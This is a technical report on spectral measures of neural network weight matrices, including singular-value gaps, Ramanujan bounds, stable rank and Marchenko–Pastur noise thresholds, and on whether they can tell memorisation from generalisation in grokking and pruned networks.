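# Spectral gaps and Ramanujan measures of weight matrices as signs of memorisation and generalisation

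## Weight matrices, singular values and delayed generalisation

A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, most of them in matrices, with at least one matrix per layer. Some researchers think that simple measures of these matrices can show whether a network has memorised its training examples or learned a rule that also works on new ones. The measures come from linear algebra, graph theory and the statistics of random matrices. Their main appeal is that they can be computed from the weights alone, which is useful because good test data can be scarce or private.

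### A layer as a matrix

A layer takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Row i of W holds the weights for output neuron i, so a layer with 128 inputs and 512 outputs has a 512 × 128 matrix. The network then applies a non-linear function to each output, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and passes the result to the next layer.

Multiplication by W stretches some inputs more than others, and the singular values of W measure how much. In two dimensions, the inputs of length 1 form a circle, which W turns into an ellipse. The singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes. By convention they are listed from largest to smallest, as σ1, σ2 and so on. "Spectrum" can mean either the full set of singular values or the set of their squares.

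A textbook chapter, *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)*, works through this example:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^TW = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. An eigenvalue of a square matrix is a number λ such that the matrix multiplies some nonzero vector by λ. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are 45 and 5, and the singular values of W are their square roots, σ1 ≈ 6.71 and σ2 ≈ 2.24. W sends the input (1, 1)/√2, which has length 1, to (3, 9)/√2, which has length σ1. No other input of length 1 has a longer output. The input (−1, 1)/√2 is at right angles to the first, and W sends it to (−3, 1)/√2, which has length σ2. These two inputs are the right singular vectors of W. The left singular vectors are the directions of the outputs, (1, 3)/√10 and (−3, 1)/√10, which are also at right angles to each other.

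Every matrix is a sum of simple pieces, one for each non-zero singular value:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The larger piece belongs to σ1. If σ1 is much larger than the other singular values, one input pattern and one output pattern account for most of the matrix. The spectral gap is the difference between the two largest values. It is 4.47 for the singular values of W and 40 for the eigenvalues of WᵀW, so a reported gap is hard to interpret without knowing which matrix it describes.

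W also has eigenvalues, 5 and 3, but most weight matrices have none because they are not square. The equation Wx = λx requires the output Wx to have as many entries as the input x. TU Delft's *Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* proves that every rectangular matrix has singular values, and gives a 3 × 2 example in which WᵀW has eigenvalues 42 and 7. Their square roots are the singular values, σ1 ≈ 6.48 and σ2 ≈ 2.65. These roots always exist because WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. Singular values are also less sensitive to small changes in the matrix. *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* gives an example of a 4 × 4 matrix whose eigenvalues are all zero. Changing one entry from 0 to 1/60,000 moves all four eigenvalues a distance of 1/10, while the singular values 3, 2 and 1 stay the same and the fourth rises from 0 to 1/60,000.

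In papers on trained networks, "eigenvalues" usually means the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W. Papers that borrow from graph theory instead treat the layer as a graph, with a node for each neuron and an edge for each weight, and use the eigenvalues of its weighted adjacency matrix. These are the singular values of W and their negatives, plus some zeros if W is not square.

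### Memorisation and generalisation

A network generalises when it gives correct answers on examples it was not trained on, and memorises when it fits the training examples but fails on others. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated pure memorisation by replacing the labels of an image data set with random ones, which left no rule to find. Standard networks still reached zero training error, with test error at chance, and training took only slightly longer than on the true labels. Neither training error nor network size alone is therefore enough to tell whether a network has generalised or memorised.

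*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which perfectly memorise the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen inputs. This suggests that memorisation may not leave a single signature in the weights.

Most real networks both memorise and generalise to some degree. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) divide the information in a model into unintended memorisation, which is information about its particular data set, and generalisation, which is information about the process that generated the data. They estimate that GPT-type language models can memorise about 3.6 bits of data per weight. For the small tasks below, accuracy on unseen examples is enough to tell the two apart.

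### Grokking

In most training runs, memorisation and generalisation develop together. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found a setting in which they occur at different times. They trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models, here with about 400,000 weights) to fill in missing entries in operation tables, such as x divided by y modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after division by 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

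With half of the division table as training data, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely changed until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. Power and colleagues named this late jump grokking. The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing 1% of the training data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. On some tables the networks never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training data, even with 95% of the entries.

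The standard task since then has been modular addition: given a and b, return the remainder of a + b after division by a prime P. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, took P = 113, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and worked out from its weights how it added. It places each number on a circle and adds angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The first matrix of the network converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The middle layers then combine them by the school identities

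$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and the output layers score each candidate answer c by

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. If a = 100 and b = 50, the sum is 150, whose angle points the same way as the angle for 37, its remainder after division by 113. With only one value of k, the margin would be very small, because some wrong answer always scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. Because the solution consists of a few pure waves, people call it the Fourier solution.

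The network's use of five waves shows in its singular values. The map from the last hidden neurons to the 113 outputs is the product of two weight matrices and could have 113 non-zero singular values, but Nanda and colleagues found that ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each wave, reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its size. Removing any of the five waves from the network's output made the loss (the error that training reduces) much worse, while removing everything except the five cut it by 70%.

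Knowing the mechanism made it possible to track its development during training. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network only memorised. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the sine and cosine mechanism formed while test loss stayed flat. From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised part faded out, and test accuracy jumped only after that. The weights therefore held much of the general solution thousands of epochs before any test score improved, which is a good reason to examine them.

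Some networks add differently. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) studied a transformer with only 11,856 weights on addition modulo 7 and modulo 10. The copies that generalised had more periodic outputs than those that memorised, but the vectors for the digits did not form the expected circle. A measure tuned to the Fourier solution could therefore miss a network that generalises in another way.

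### Weight decay and the weight norm

Weight decay multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1 at every training step. This number is commonly 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and λ is the strength of the decay. Researchers track the effect of weight decay through the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. For a single matrix, that sum equals the sum of the squared singular values. In the example above, 9 + 16 + 25 and 45 + 5 both equal 50. The weight norm is therefore a crude spectral measure. Weight decay alone would shrink every singular value, and the gaps between them, by the same proportion.

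Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained grokking in terms of the weight norm. Plotted against this norm, training loss is typically L-shaped, staying low above some point, while test loss is U-shaped and low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data at that large norm, and weight decay then slowly reduces the norm to the range where the network generalises. Guided by this explanation, they induced grokking on images, text and molecules.

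*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) explains more fully what weight decay does after the network has fitted its training data. Because decay keeps pulling the weights back, a little training error always remains, and it is proportionally largest for the parts of the task that the network's current features represent worst. This error keeps the features changing. From this, the paper derives a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) and predicts that, as decay increases, the network first fails to generalise and then fails to fit even its training data. A grid of 84 × 90 trained networks matched the prediction. The paper also notes that some linear models show the same timing although their features cannot change, so the timing alone does not confirm the mechanism.

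Grokking can occur without weight decay, though the experimental evidence is mixed. Nanda and colleagues got no grokking without decay or some other regularisation (any method that constrains the weights). But the million-step run of Power and colleagues used no decay, though in their other experiments decay more than halved the data needed. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model simple enough for proofs, in which one weak input feature always predicts the label and many noise features carry no information about it. Training quickly fits the labels using the noise features and takes far longer to amplify the real feature. The delay occurs even without decay, and too much decay keeps the model from ever reaching the target accuracy.

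The best amount of weight decay varies a lot between set-ups. Ootani trained the small transformer on addition modulo 10 and counted a run as grokked if it reached 70% accuracy on unseen pairs. The share of successful runs was 20% without decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. Most of these rates rest on ten runs each, though the 27% matches 81 successes in a batch of 300. Individual outcomes were sensitive to rounding. Changing the number of processor threads from one to four, which affects only rounding, changed whether 49 of 300 runs succeeded but barely changed the total number of successes. The model also memorised only slightly before it generalised, so these rates reflect how often it generalised more than how long generalisation was delayed.

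Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, ran 384 configurations of a plain fully connected network on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of these, 356 finished and 297 grokked. For those 297 the time to generalise fits

$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\, D^{-2.04}\, \eta^{-0.50}\, \lambda^{-0.64}$$

where H is the width of the network and D the fraction of the table in the training set. Doubling the data makes grokking about four times faster, doubling the decay about 1.6 times, and doubling the width only 1.2 times. The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T. Its exponents for η and λ are well short of the −1 that Pracher and colleagues derive, though their result is for weak decay and a different training loss.

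Kataria's best decay values are Ootani's worst. A third sweep, in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), helps by covering a wider range:

| Weight decay | Ootani | *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* | Kataria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | – |
| 0.001 | – | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 27% | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10 of 10 | under 60% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 10 of 10 | nearly all |
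| 2.0 | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| 3.0 | – | – | nearly all |
| 5.0 | – | 0 of 10 | – |

Grokking seems to occur within a range of settings that depends on the model and the training recipe. The product ηλ alone does not explain why the studies' results differ, since Kataria's networks grokked at values of ηλ well above those at which the others failed.

Kataria also tracked the weight norm in 20 runs. In all 14 that had a real delay, the norm fell steadily, and it had fallen to a median of 0.42 times its value at memorisation by the time the network generalised. But networks can also grok without a falling norm. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the norm fixed throughout training, at various multiples of the value where grokking normally happens, and the networks still grokked. The delay roughly doubled each time the fixed norm was raised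 by a tenth of the normal value. Truong and colleagues also cite reports of grokking while the norm rises. Any spectral measure that mostly follows the overall size of the weights may therefore track the speed of grokking in one kind of set-up but reveal little about which solution the network has reached.

### Pruning, masks and lottery tickets

Much of the work on Ramanujan measures concerns pruned networks. Pruning deletes weights, usually the smallest, and a mask marks each kept weight with a 1 and each removed weight with a 0. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a randomly initialised network, pruned it, and reset the remaining weights to their values before training. They repeated this training, pruning and resetting over several rounds. The resulting small networks, which they called winning tickets, were often under 10–20% of the original size and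 reached the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. When they kept a ticket's mask but drew new random starting weights, the network did far worse. The mask therefore does not fully explain the ticket's success, which limits what we could learn from a measure computed from the mask alone.

Two copies of the modular addition network, saved at epochs 2,000 and 15,000, both fit their training pairs almost perfectly. Could someone given both copies, without data or labels, tell from the matrices alone which has memorised its pairs and which can add?

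## The spectral gap and the Ramanujan bound, from graphs to weight matrices

Two of the measures researchers have tried as signs of memorisation and generalisation, the spectral gap and the Ramanujan bound, come from graph theory, where they describe how well connected a network of nodes is. A layer is also a network of nodes, but its connections have sizes and signs, and the theorems about graphs only partly apply to it.

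### Bottlenecks and Cheeger's inequality

A graph is a set of nodes with edges that join some pairs of them. Its adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. In a d-regular graph, every node has exactly d edges. Multiplying A by a list of numbers, one per node, replaces each node's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. If every node starts with 1, every node ends with d, so d is an eigenvalue of A, and it is always the largest. The second-largest eigenvalue, λ2, depends on how the edges are arranged, and d − λ2 is the graph's spectral gap.

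The gap matters in the study of expanders, which Lubotzky (2011), in *Expander Graphs in Pure and Applied Mathematics*, describes as sparse graphs that are nevertheless highly connected. The Cheeger constant h measures how connected a graph is. For any split of the nodes into two groups, we can divide the number of edges between the groups by the size of the smaller group, and h is the lowest value this gives over all splits. A low h means the graph has a bottleneck, a large group of nodes with few edges to the rest. In an expander family, the graphs grow without limit while d stays fixed and h stays above some positive number.

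Trying every split of a large graph would take far too long, but eigenvalues are quick to compute. Cheeger's inequality connects the two:

$$\frac{d-\lambda_2}{2} \;\le\; h \;\le\; \sqrt{d^2-\lambda_2^2}$$

For example, two graphs can both have eight nodes and three edges at each node but have different spectral gaps. The first is a cube, with λ2 = 1 and a gap of 2. The split that cuts the fewest edges per node separates two opposite faces and cuts four edges, so h = 4/4 = 1. The second graph has two groups of four nodes. Within each group, every pair of nodes is connected except one, and two edges join the nodes in that pair to their counterparts in the other group. Separating the groups cuts only two edges, so h = 2/4 = 0.5. This graph has λ2 = √5, or about 2.24, and a gap of only about 0.76.

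The second graph also shows why a bottleneck raises λ2. If we put +1 on each node of one group and −1 on each node of the other, and multiply this list by A, the four nodes without a link to the other group triple their value and the four nodes with such a link keep theirs. The values grow by a factor of 2 on average. For any list that sums to zero, growth in this sense is at most a factor of λ2, so λ2 is at least 2. A similar list exists for any graph with a bottleneck, so a large gap rules bottlenecks out.

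A large gap also makes a random walk spread out quickly. Suppose a walker follows a randomly chosen edge at each step. If the graph is connected and not bipartite (a term explained below), Lubotzky shows that after t steps the walker's probabilities are within a distance (λ/d)ᵗ of an even spread, where λ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue other than ±d. With d = 10 and λ = 6, the distance is below 0.01 after ten steps. Pruning researchers often have this kind of result in mind when they write that information flows freely through a layer. The analogy is loose, because a signal crosses a layer once in one direction, while a random walker on the layer's graph would keep going back and forth.

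### Why the gap has a limit

For a fixed d, the gap of a large graph cannot be arbitrarily big. We can show this by counting the two-step walks that return to their starting node. Each node has d of them, one out and back along each edge, so a graph with n nodes has nd. This number equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and the largest eigenvalue contributes only d² to it. If n is large, the other squares must average about d, so at least one other eigenvalue has an absolute value of about √d or more.

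Longer walks nearly double this estimate. Consider a walk of 2k steps that returns to its start by retracing its own path, with k steps outwards and k steps back. The outward and backward steps can alternate in roughly 4ᵏ different orders, and each outward step offers at least d − 1 choices. Every node of every d-regular graph therefore has at least about

$$4^k(d-1)^k = \left(2\sqrt{d-1}\right)^{2k}$$

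returning walks, and some eigenvalue besides ±d must be close to 2√(d−1) or larger to account for them. This is the Alon–Boppana theorem. As *Bass notes of random hyperbolic surfaces of large genus* (2026) explains, 2√(d−1) is also the largest absolute value in the spectrum of an infinite tree with d edges at every node. A tree has no cycles, so the retracing walks are the only returning walks it has.

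A Ramanujan graph is a d-regular graph whose eigenvalues, apart from d itself (and −d, if the graph is bipartite), all lie between −2√(d−1) and 2√(d−1). For d = 10 the bound is 6, so the gap is at least 4, and in large graphs it cannot be much larger. Small graphs can satisfy the bound easily, and both of the eight-node graphs above satisfy their bound of 2.83, including the one with the bottleneck.

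The first Ramanujan graphs, from 1988, relied on a conjecture of Srinivasa Ramanujan that Pierre Deligne had proved. In 2011 Lubotzky listed d = 7 as the smallest degree for which nobody knew whether infinitely many Ramanujan graphs exist. In 2025 Huang, McKenzie and Yau used random regular graphs to prove that infinitely many exist for every degree.

*On the eigenvalues of Erdös–Rényi random bipartite graphs* (Ashcroft, 2021) cites Friedman's result that a large random d-regular graph almost always comes within any chosen margin of the bound, so a near-Ramanujan graph is not unusual. The expander mixing lemma states that the number of edges between any two sets of nodes S and T differs from the number expected by chance, d|S||T|/n, by at most λ√(|S||T|). A small λ therefore means that the edges are spread evenly, as in a random graph, and a pruning mask can have this property without any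 learning.

### A layer as a bipartite graph

A layer's graph is bipartite, which means its nodes form two sides, here inputs and outputs, and every edge joins one side to the other. *A Study on the Ramanujan Graph Property of Winning Lottery Tickets* (Pal, Biswas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two graphs for each layer, an unweighted one from the mask and a weighted one from the weights. It treats convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, in the same way. A layer with 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, becomes a graph with 27 nodes on one side and 64 on the other.

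Let B be the table of connections, with a row for each node on one side and a column for each node on the other. The adjacency matrix of the whole graph is then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & B \\ B^T & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If B turns a list v into σu and Bᵀ turns u into σv, then A multiplies the combined list (u, v) by σ and the list (u, −v) by −σ. This explains the pairs of eigenvalues ±σ mentioned in the previous section. In papers on pruning, the "largest non-trivial eigenvalue" of a layer normally means σ2.

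The two sides of a layer usually have different numbers of nodes and so different degrees. If every left node has dL edges and every right node has dR, the largest singular value is √(dL·dR). A theorem of Feng and Li, which *Existence and polynomial time construction of biregular, bipartite Ramanujan graphs* (2021) states, says that in large graphs σ2 cannot stay below

$$\sqrt{d_L-1}+\sqrt{d_R-1}.$$

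When the two degrees are equal, this bound becomes 2√(d−1). The explanation is also the same as for equal degrees, since *X-Ramanujan Graphs* (2019) gives the general bound as the spectral radius of an infinite tree whose nodes alternate between the two degrees.

Burnwal, Sinha and Vidyasagar (2019), in *New and Explicit Constructions of Unbalanced Ramanujan Bipartite Graphs*, show how to construct graphs that meet the two-sided bound. One of them has 25 nodes with three edges each on one side and 15 nodes with five edges each on the other, so it uses 75 of the 375 possible edges. Its largest singular value is √15 ≈ 3.87, and the others are all √5 ≈ 2.24 or zero, below the bound of √2 + √4 ≈ 3.41. The same nodes could instead form five separate blocks, each joining five nodes from the first side to three from the second with every possible edge. Every node would keep the same degree, but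 five singular values would equal 3.87, so σ2 would exceed the bound. Whether this is bad for a neural network depends on the task, since separate blocks might suit a task with five independent parts.

Random two-sided graphs, like random regular graphs, come close to the limit. *On the second eigenvalue of random bipartite biregular graphs* (2020) states that almost all of them have a σ2 no more than a small margin above the bound, and that this margin shrinks as the graphs grow. Burnwal and colleagues put this slightly too strongly when they write that the share of such graphs that meet the bound approaches one. Because a random graph can fall on either side of the bound, a small positive or negative difference is hard to interpret.

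Random pruning does not give every neuron the same number of connections, so the closest model is a graph that keeps each edge independently with probability p. For such graphs, Ashcroft proves only that σ2 stays within a constant factor of the bound, and this result is weak for small layers. With 500 nodes on one side, 48 on the other and p = 0.4, Ashcroft's formula allows σ2 to be as large as 67, which is more than σ1 (about 62).

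### The Ramanujan gap and the weighted spectral gap

Hoang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Pruning at Initialization through the Lens of Ramanujan Graph*, turned the bound into a score for pruned layers. Their Ramanujan gap is

$$\Delta_r = \sqrt{d_L-1}+\sqrt{d_R-1}-\sigma_2(M),$$

where M is the mask and dL and dR are now the average degrees on the two sides. A negative value means that the layer breaks the bound. The score requires both averages to be at least 3.

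Because the bound uses average degrees, a few neurons with many connections can make the score negative by themselves. Suppose a layer with 500 inputs and 48 outputs keeps a tenth of its weights. The average degrees are 4.8 and 50, and the bound is 8.9. If two of the output neurons keep 100 weights each and share no inputs, σ2 is at least √100 = 10, however well connected the rest of the layer is. Hoang and colleagues recognise this problem and propose a second score that averages the gaps of regular subgraphs within the mask.

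The same group introduced the weighted spectral gap in a later paper. Hoang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Prune by Magnitude! Your Mask Topology is Another Secret Weapon*, define it as

$$\lambda = \sigma_1(|W|)-\sigma_2(|W|),$$

where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. Despite the similar names, the two gaps measure different objects. The Ramanujan gap depends only on which weights are non-zero. It would stay the same if someone replaced all the remaining weights with random numbers, which is what ruined the winning tickets of Frankle and Carbin. The weighted spectral gap depends on how large the weights are, but not on their signs. Flipping the signs of a trained network's weights at random would almost certainly destroy its accuracy, yet the weighted spectral gap of every layer would be exactly the same.

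Removing the signs can also create a gap that the layer itself does not have:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad |W|=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both singular values of W are √2, so its gap is zero. The singular values of |W| are 2 and 0, so the weighted spectral gap is 2. W keeps two input directions apart and stretches them equally, while |W| maps every input onto a single line.

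Hoang and colleagues compare the weighted spectral gap to the Cheeger constant as a test for bottlenecks. The comparison holds only in part, because the form of Cheeger's inequality above applies only when every node has the same total connection strength. For example, a layer could have just two connections, one of strength 10 from input 1 to output 1 and one of strength 1 from input 2 to output 2. Nothing connects the two halves, which is the worst possible bottleneck, but the weighted spectral gap is 10 − 1 = 9. One remedy is to divide each weight by the square root of the product of its two neurons' total strengths. Both singular values become 1, so the gap is zero, as it should be for a graph in two pieces.

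The formulas also vary between papers. *Don't Just Prune by Magnitude!* states the Ramanujan gap with 2√(d−1), where d is the average degree over all nodes. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023) reports that the weighted spectral gap rises during memorisation and narrows as a network generalises. It gives the bound as √(2d−1). This may be a misprint, because √(2d−1) is smaller than 2√(d−1) for any d of 2 or more, so by the Alon–Boppana theorem large regular graphs could never meet it. For an unpruned layer of 500 by 48 neurons, the three versions of the bound are 29.2, 18.6 and 13.2. Minegishi and colleagues also describe the weighted gap without saying that they remove the signs of the weights.

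### Both gaps on one layer

The network that Minegishi and colleagues trained on addition modulo 67 has a layer with 500 inputs and 48 outputs, which is a convenient size for a test case. The calculations below are original to this report.

Before any pruning, every input connects to every output. The mask is a table of 24,000 ones, its largest singular value is √24,000 ≈ 155, and all the others are zero. Each input has 48 edges and each output has 500, so the Ramanujan gap is

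$$\sqrt{499}+\sqrt{47}-0 \approx 29.2.$$

This number depends only on the layer's shape. It is the same before training, after memorisation and after generalisation, because ordinary training almost never makes a weight exactly zero. If a paper reports that the Ramanujan gap of an unpruned network changed during training, it must have either counted weights below a threshold as missing or computed σ2 from the weights themselves.

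The gap depends heavily on how many weights the threshold keeps. The table shows what to expect when those weights are chosen at random. It relies on a standard result about large random matrices. If the entries of an m × n matrix are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s, its largest singular value is close to s(√m + √n).

| Weights kept | Ramanujan bound | σ2 of a random mask | Ramanujan gap |
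|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29.2 | 0 | 29.2 |
| 70% | 24.4 | about 13 | about 11 |
| 40% | 18.4 | about 14 | about 4 |
| 10% | 8.9 | about 9 | near 0 |

The gap falls from 29 to almost nothing even though every mask is random. Weight decay could produce the same trend under a fixed threshold by pushing more weights below it. One would have to compare a mask's Ramanujan gap with the gaps of random masks that keep the same number of weights to learn anything about structure.

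Before training, the same layer already has a weighted spectral gap of between 4.7 and 4.8. Minegishi and colleagues draw the initial weights from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1/√500, or about 0.045, so the absolute values of the weights have a mean of about 0.036 and a standard deviation of about 0.027. A 500 × 48 matrix with 0.036 in every position has a single non-zero singular value, about 5.5. The variation around the mean contributes singular values of up to 0.027 × (√500 + √48) ≈ 0.8. The two largest singular values of |W| are therefore about 5.5 and 0.8, and the gap is the difference between them.

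This gap exists only because removing the signs of the entries gives them a positive average. With the signs kept, the two largest singular values of W are about 1.29 and 1.27. The gap therefore starts at about 4.8 if the signs are removed and 0.03 if they are kept.

Finally, halving every weight in the layer halves all the singular values of |W| and reduces the gap to about 2.4, but it does not change the network's answers. The layer feeds into a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so halving the function's input halves its output. The later layers have no constant terms, so every candidate answer gets half its old score and the highest-scoring answer stays the same. Doubling the next layer's weights would restore the original scores. The rescaled network would then give the same outputs as the original for every input, although their weighted spectral gaps would differ in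 both layers.

Such rescaling happens in practice. Minegishi and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1.0, and with these settings weight decay alone would halve all the weights, and therefore the gap, in about 690 steps. A falling weighted spectral gap may mean that the layer has come to use more directions, or only that its weights have shrunk. Since the weight norm usually falls during grokking, we cannot tell which from a plot of the gap against training time.

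### Measures free of scale

Several other measures do not change when all the weights of a layer are multiplied by the same factor. The simplest is the ratio σ1/σ2. Burnwal and colleagues describe Ramanujan graphs as those for which the inverse ratio, σ2/σ1, is as small as possible. However, σ1/σ2 uses only two singular values and becomes huge when σ2 is close to zero.

The stable rank uses the whole spectrum:

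$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is 1 if the matrix has only one non-zero singular value, and r if it has r non-zero singular values that are all equal. Its numerator is the square of the weight norm from the previous section, so it measures how much of that norm lies outside the leading direction.

Spectral entropy treats the squared singular values as shares of a total:

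$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}$$

It is 0 when only one singular value is nonzero and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of singular values, when they are all equal. Small singular values affect it more than they affect the stable rank. Some authors use σi instead of σi² for the shares, which gives different numbers.

For the 2 × 2 matrix in the previous section, with squared singular values 45 and 5, the ratio σ1/σ2 is 3, the stable rank is 50/45 ≈ 1.1 and the entropy is 0.33 out of a possible 0.69. For the untrained 500 × 48 layer, the approximate values are:

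| Matrix | Gap σ1 − σ2 | σ1/σ2 | Stable rank | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.03 | 1.02 | 29 | 3.8 |
| \|W\| | 4.8 | 7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| \|W\| with all weights halved | 2.4 | 7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Halving the weights changes only the gap, but taking their absolute values changes every measure. Even a scale-invariant measure therefore depends on whether the matrix keeps the signs of the weights. The stable rank and the entropy also depend on the shape of the layer, so neither can be compared directly between a layer with 48 outputs and one with 500.

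The choice of measure matters for the Fourier solution to modular addition. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, this solution took up ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five waves. A matrix with ten equally strong directions and no others would have a gap of 0 and a ratio σ1/σ2 of 1, almost the same as the random matrix W in the table, which has no structure. Its stable rank and entropy would be 10 and 2.3, however, against 29 and 3.8 for the random matrix. A real network's waves will differ in strength, but the sine and cosine of the same wave tend to be about equally strong. A network could therefore have learned modular addition well and still show almost no gap between σ1 and σ2.

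## What random matrix theory says a leading eigenvalue can show

Even an untrained layer has a largest singular value, so we need to know how large that value would be by chance before we interpret it. Random matrix theory predicts this precisely for large matrices, and it also gives the minimum strength at which a learned direction becomes visible in the spectrum. The spectrum alone can't show whether that direction helps on new examples.

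### The spectrum of pure noise

Take an n × m matrix W, with n at least as large as m, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. The individual eigenvalues of WᵀW differ from one draw to the next, but in a large matrix their histogram almost always has the same shape. Marchenko and Pastur published the formula for it in 1967:

$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi m s^2\lambda},\qquad \lambda_\pm=s^2\left(\sqrt n\pm\sqrt m\right)^2$$

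The range from λ₋ to λ₊ is the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. The singular values of W are the square roots of these eigenvalues, so they run from s(√n − √m) to s(√n + √m). For the untrained layer from the previous section, with 500 inputs, 48 outputs and s = 1/√500, this range is 0.69 to 1.31, so the largest singular value is almost twice the smallest.

The law assumes that the entries are independent, have the same mean and spread, and include few extreme values. Their distribution otherwise makes no difference. The edges are exact only in the limit of infinite matrix size. In a 500 by 48 layer, the largest singular value averages about 1.29 and varies by about 0.02 between random draws. In *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) allow for this variation by counting only values clearly above the edge as outliers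 in trained layers.

### One learned direction in the noise

Suppose training adds a single direction to the noise, so that W = X + θuvᵀ, where X is the random matrix, u and v are unit vectors, and θ is the strength of the learned direction. Without the noise, W would have one non-zero singular value, θ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) worked out how the noise changes the singular values in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*.

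Let z be a singular value of W that lies above the bulk, with singular vectors a and b, so that Wb = za and Wᵀa = zb. Eliminating b from these two equations gives

$$(z^2-XX^T)\,a = z\theta\,(v\cdot b)\,u+\theta\,(u\cdot a)\,Xv.$$

We can solve this for a and take the product of both sides with u. If the learned direction is unrelated to the noise, two things happen in a large matrix. The term with Xv becomes negligible, and the remaining term depends only on an average over the noise. This average, g_n(z), is the mean of z/(z² − x²), where x² runs over the n eigenvalues of XXᵀ. The result is u·a = θ g_n(z)(v·b). Eliminating a instead of b gives v·b = θ g_m(z)(u·a), where g_m is the same average over the m eigenvalues of XᵀX. Together they require

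$$g_n(z)\,g_m(z)=\frac{1}{\theta^2}.$$

The left side is largest at the edge of the bulk, where the Marchenko–Pastur law gives it the value 1/(s²√(nm)), and it falls as z increases. If θ is small, 1/θ² is larger than this maximum. The equation then has no solution, and no singular value leaves the bulk. The smallest visible strength is therefore

$$\theta_c=s\,(nm)^{1/4},$$

the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold. Above it, solving for z gives the position of the outlier:

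$$\sigma_1=\frac{\sqrt{(\theta^2+ns^2)(\theta^2+ms^2)}}{\theta}$$

For the 500 × 48 layer, the threshold is about 0.56. The table also shows the squared cosine of the angle between the observed and true singular vectors, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Match on the input side | Match on the output side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.31 (the edge) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.33 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
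| 1 | 1.48 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

A learned direction of strength 0.5 does not show up in the largest singular value or its vectors, but it could still matter a great deal to the network. If an input of length 1 points exactly along that direction, the noise contributes an output of length about 0.31 and the learned part contributes 0.5. So a layer's response to some input can come mainly from what it has learned, even when its spectrum is that of a random matrix. Directions slightly above the threshold are also hard to detect, because at θ = 0.7 the outlier is only two or three standard deviations above the typical largest singular value of pure noise.

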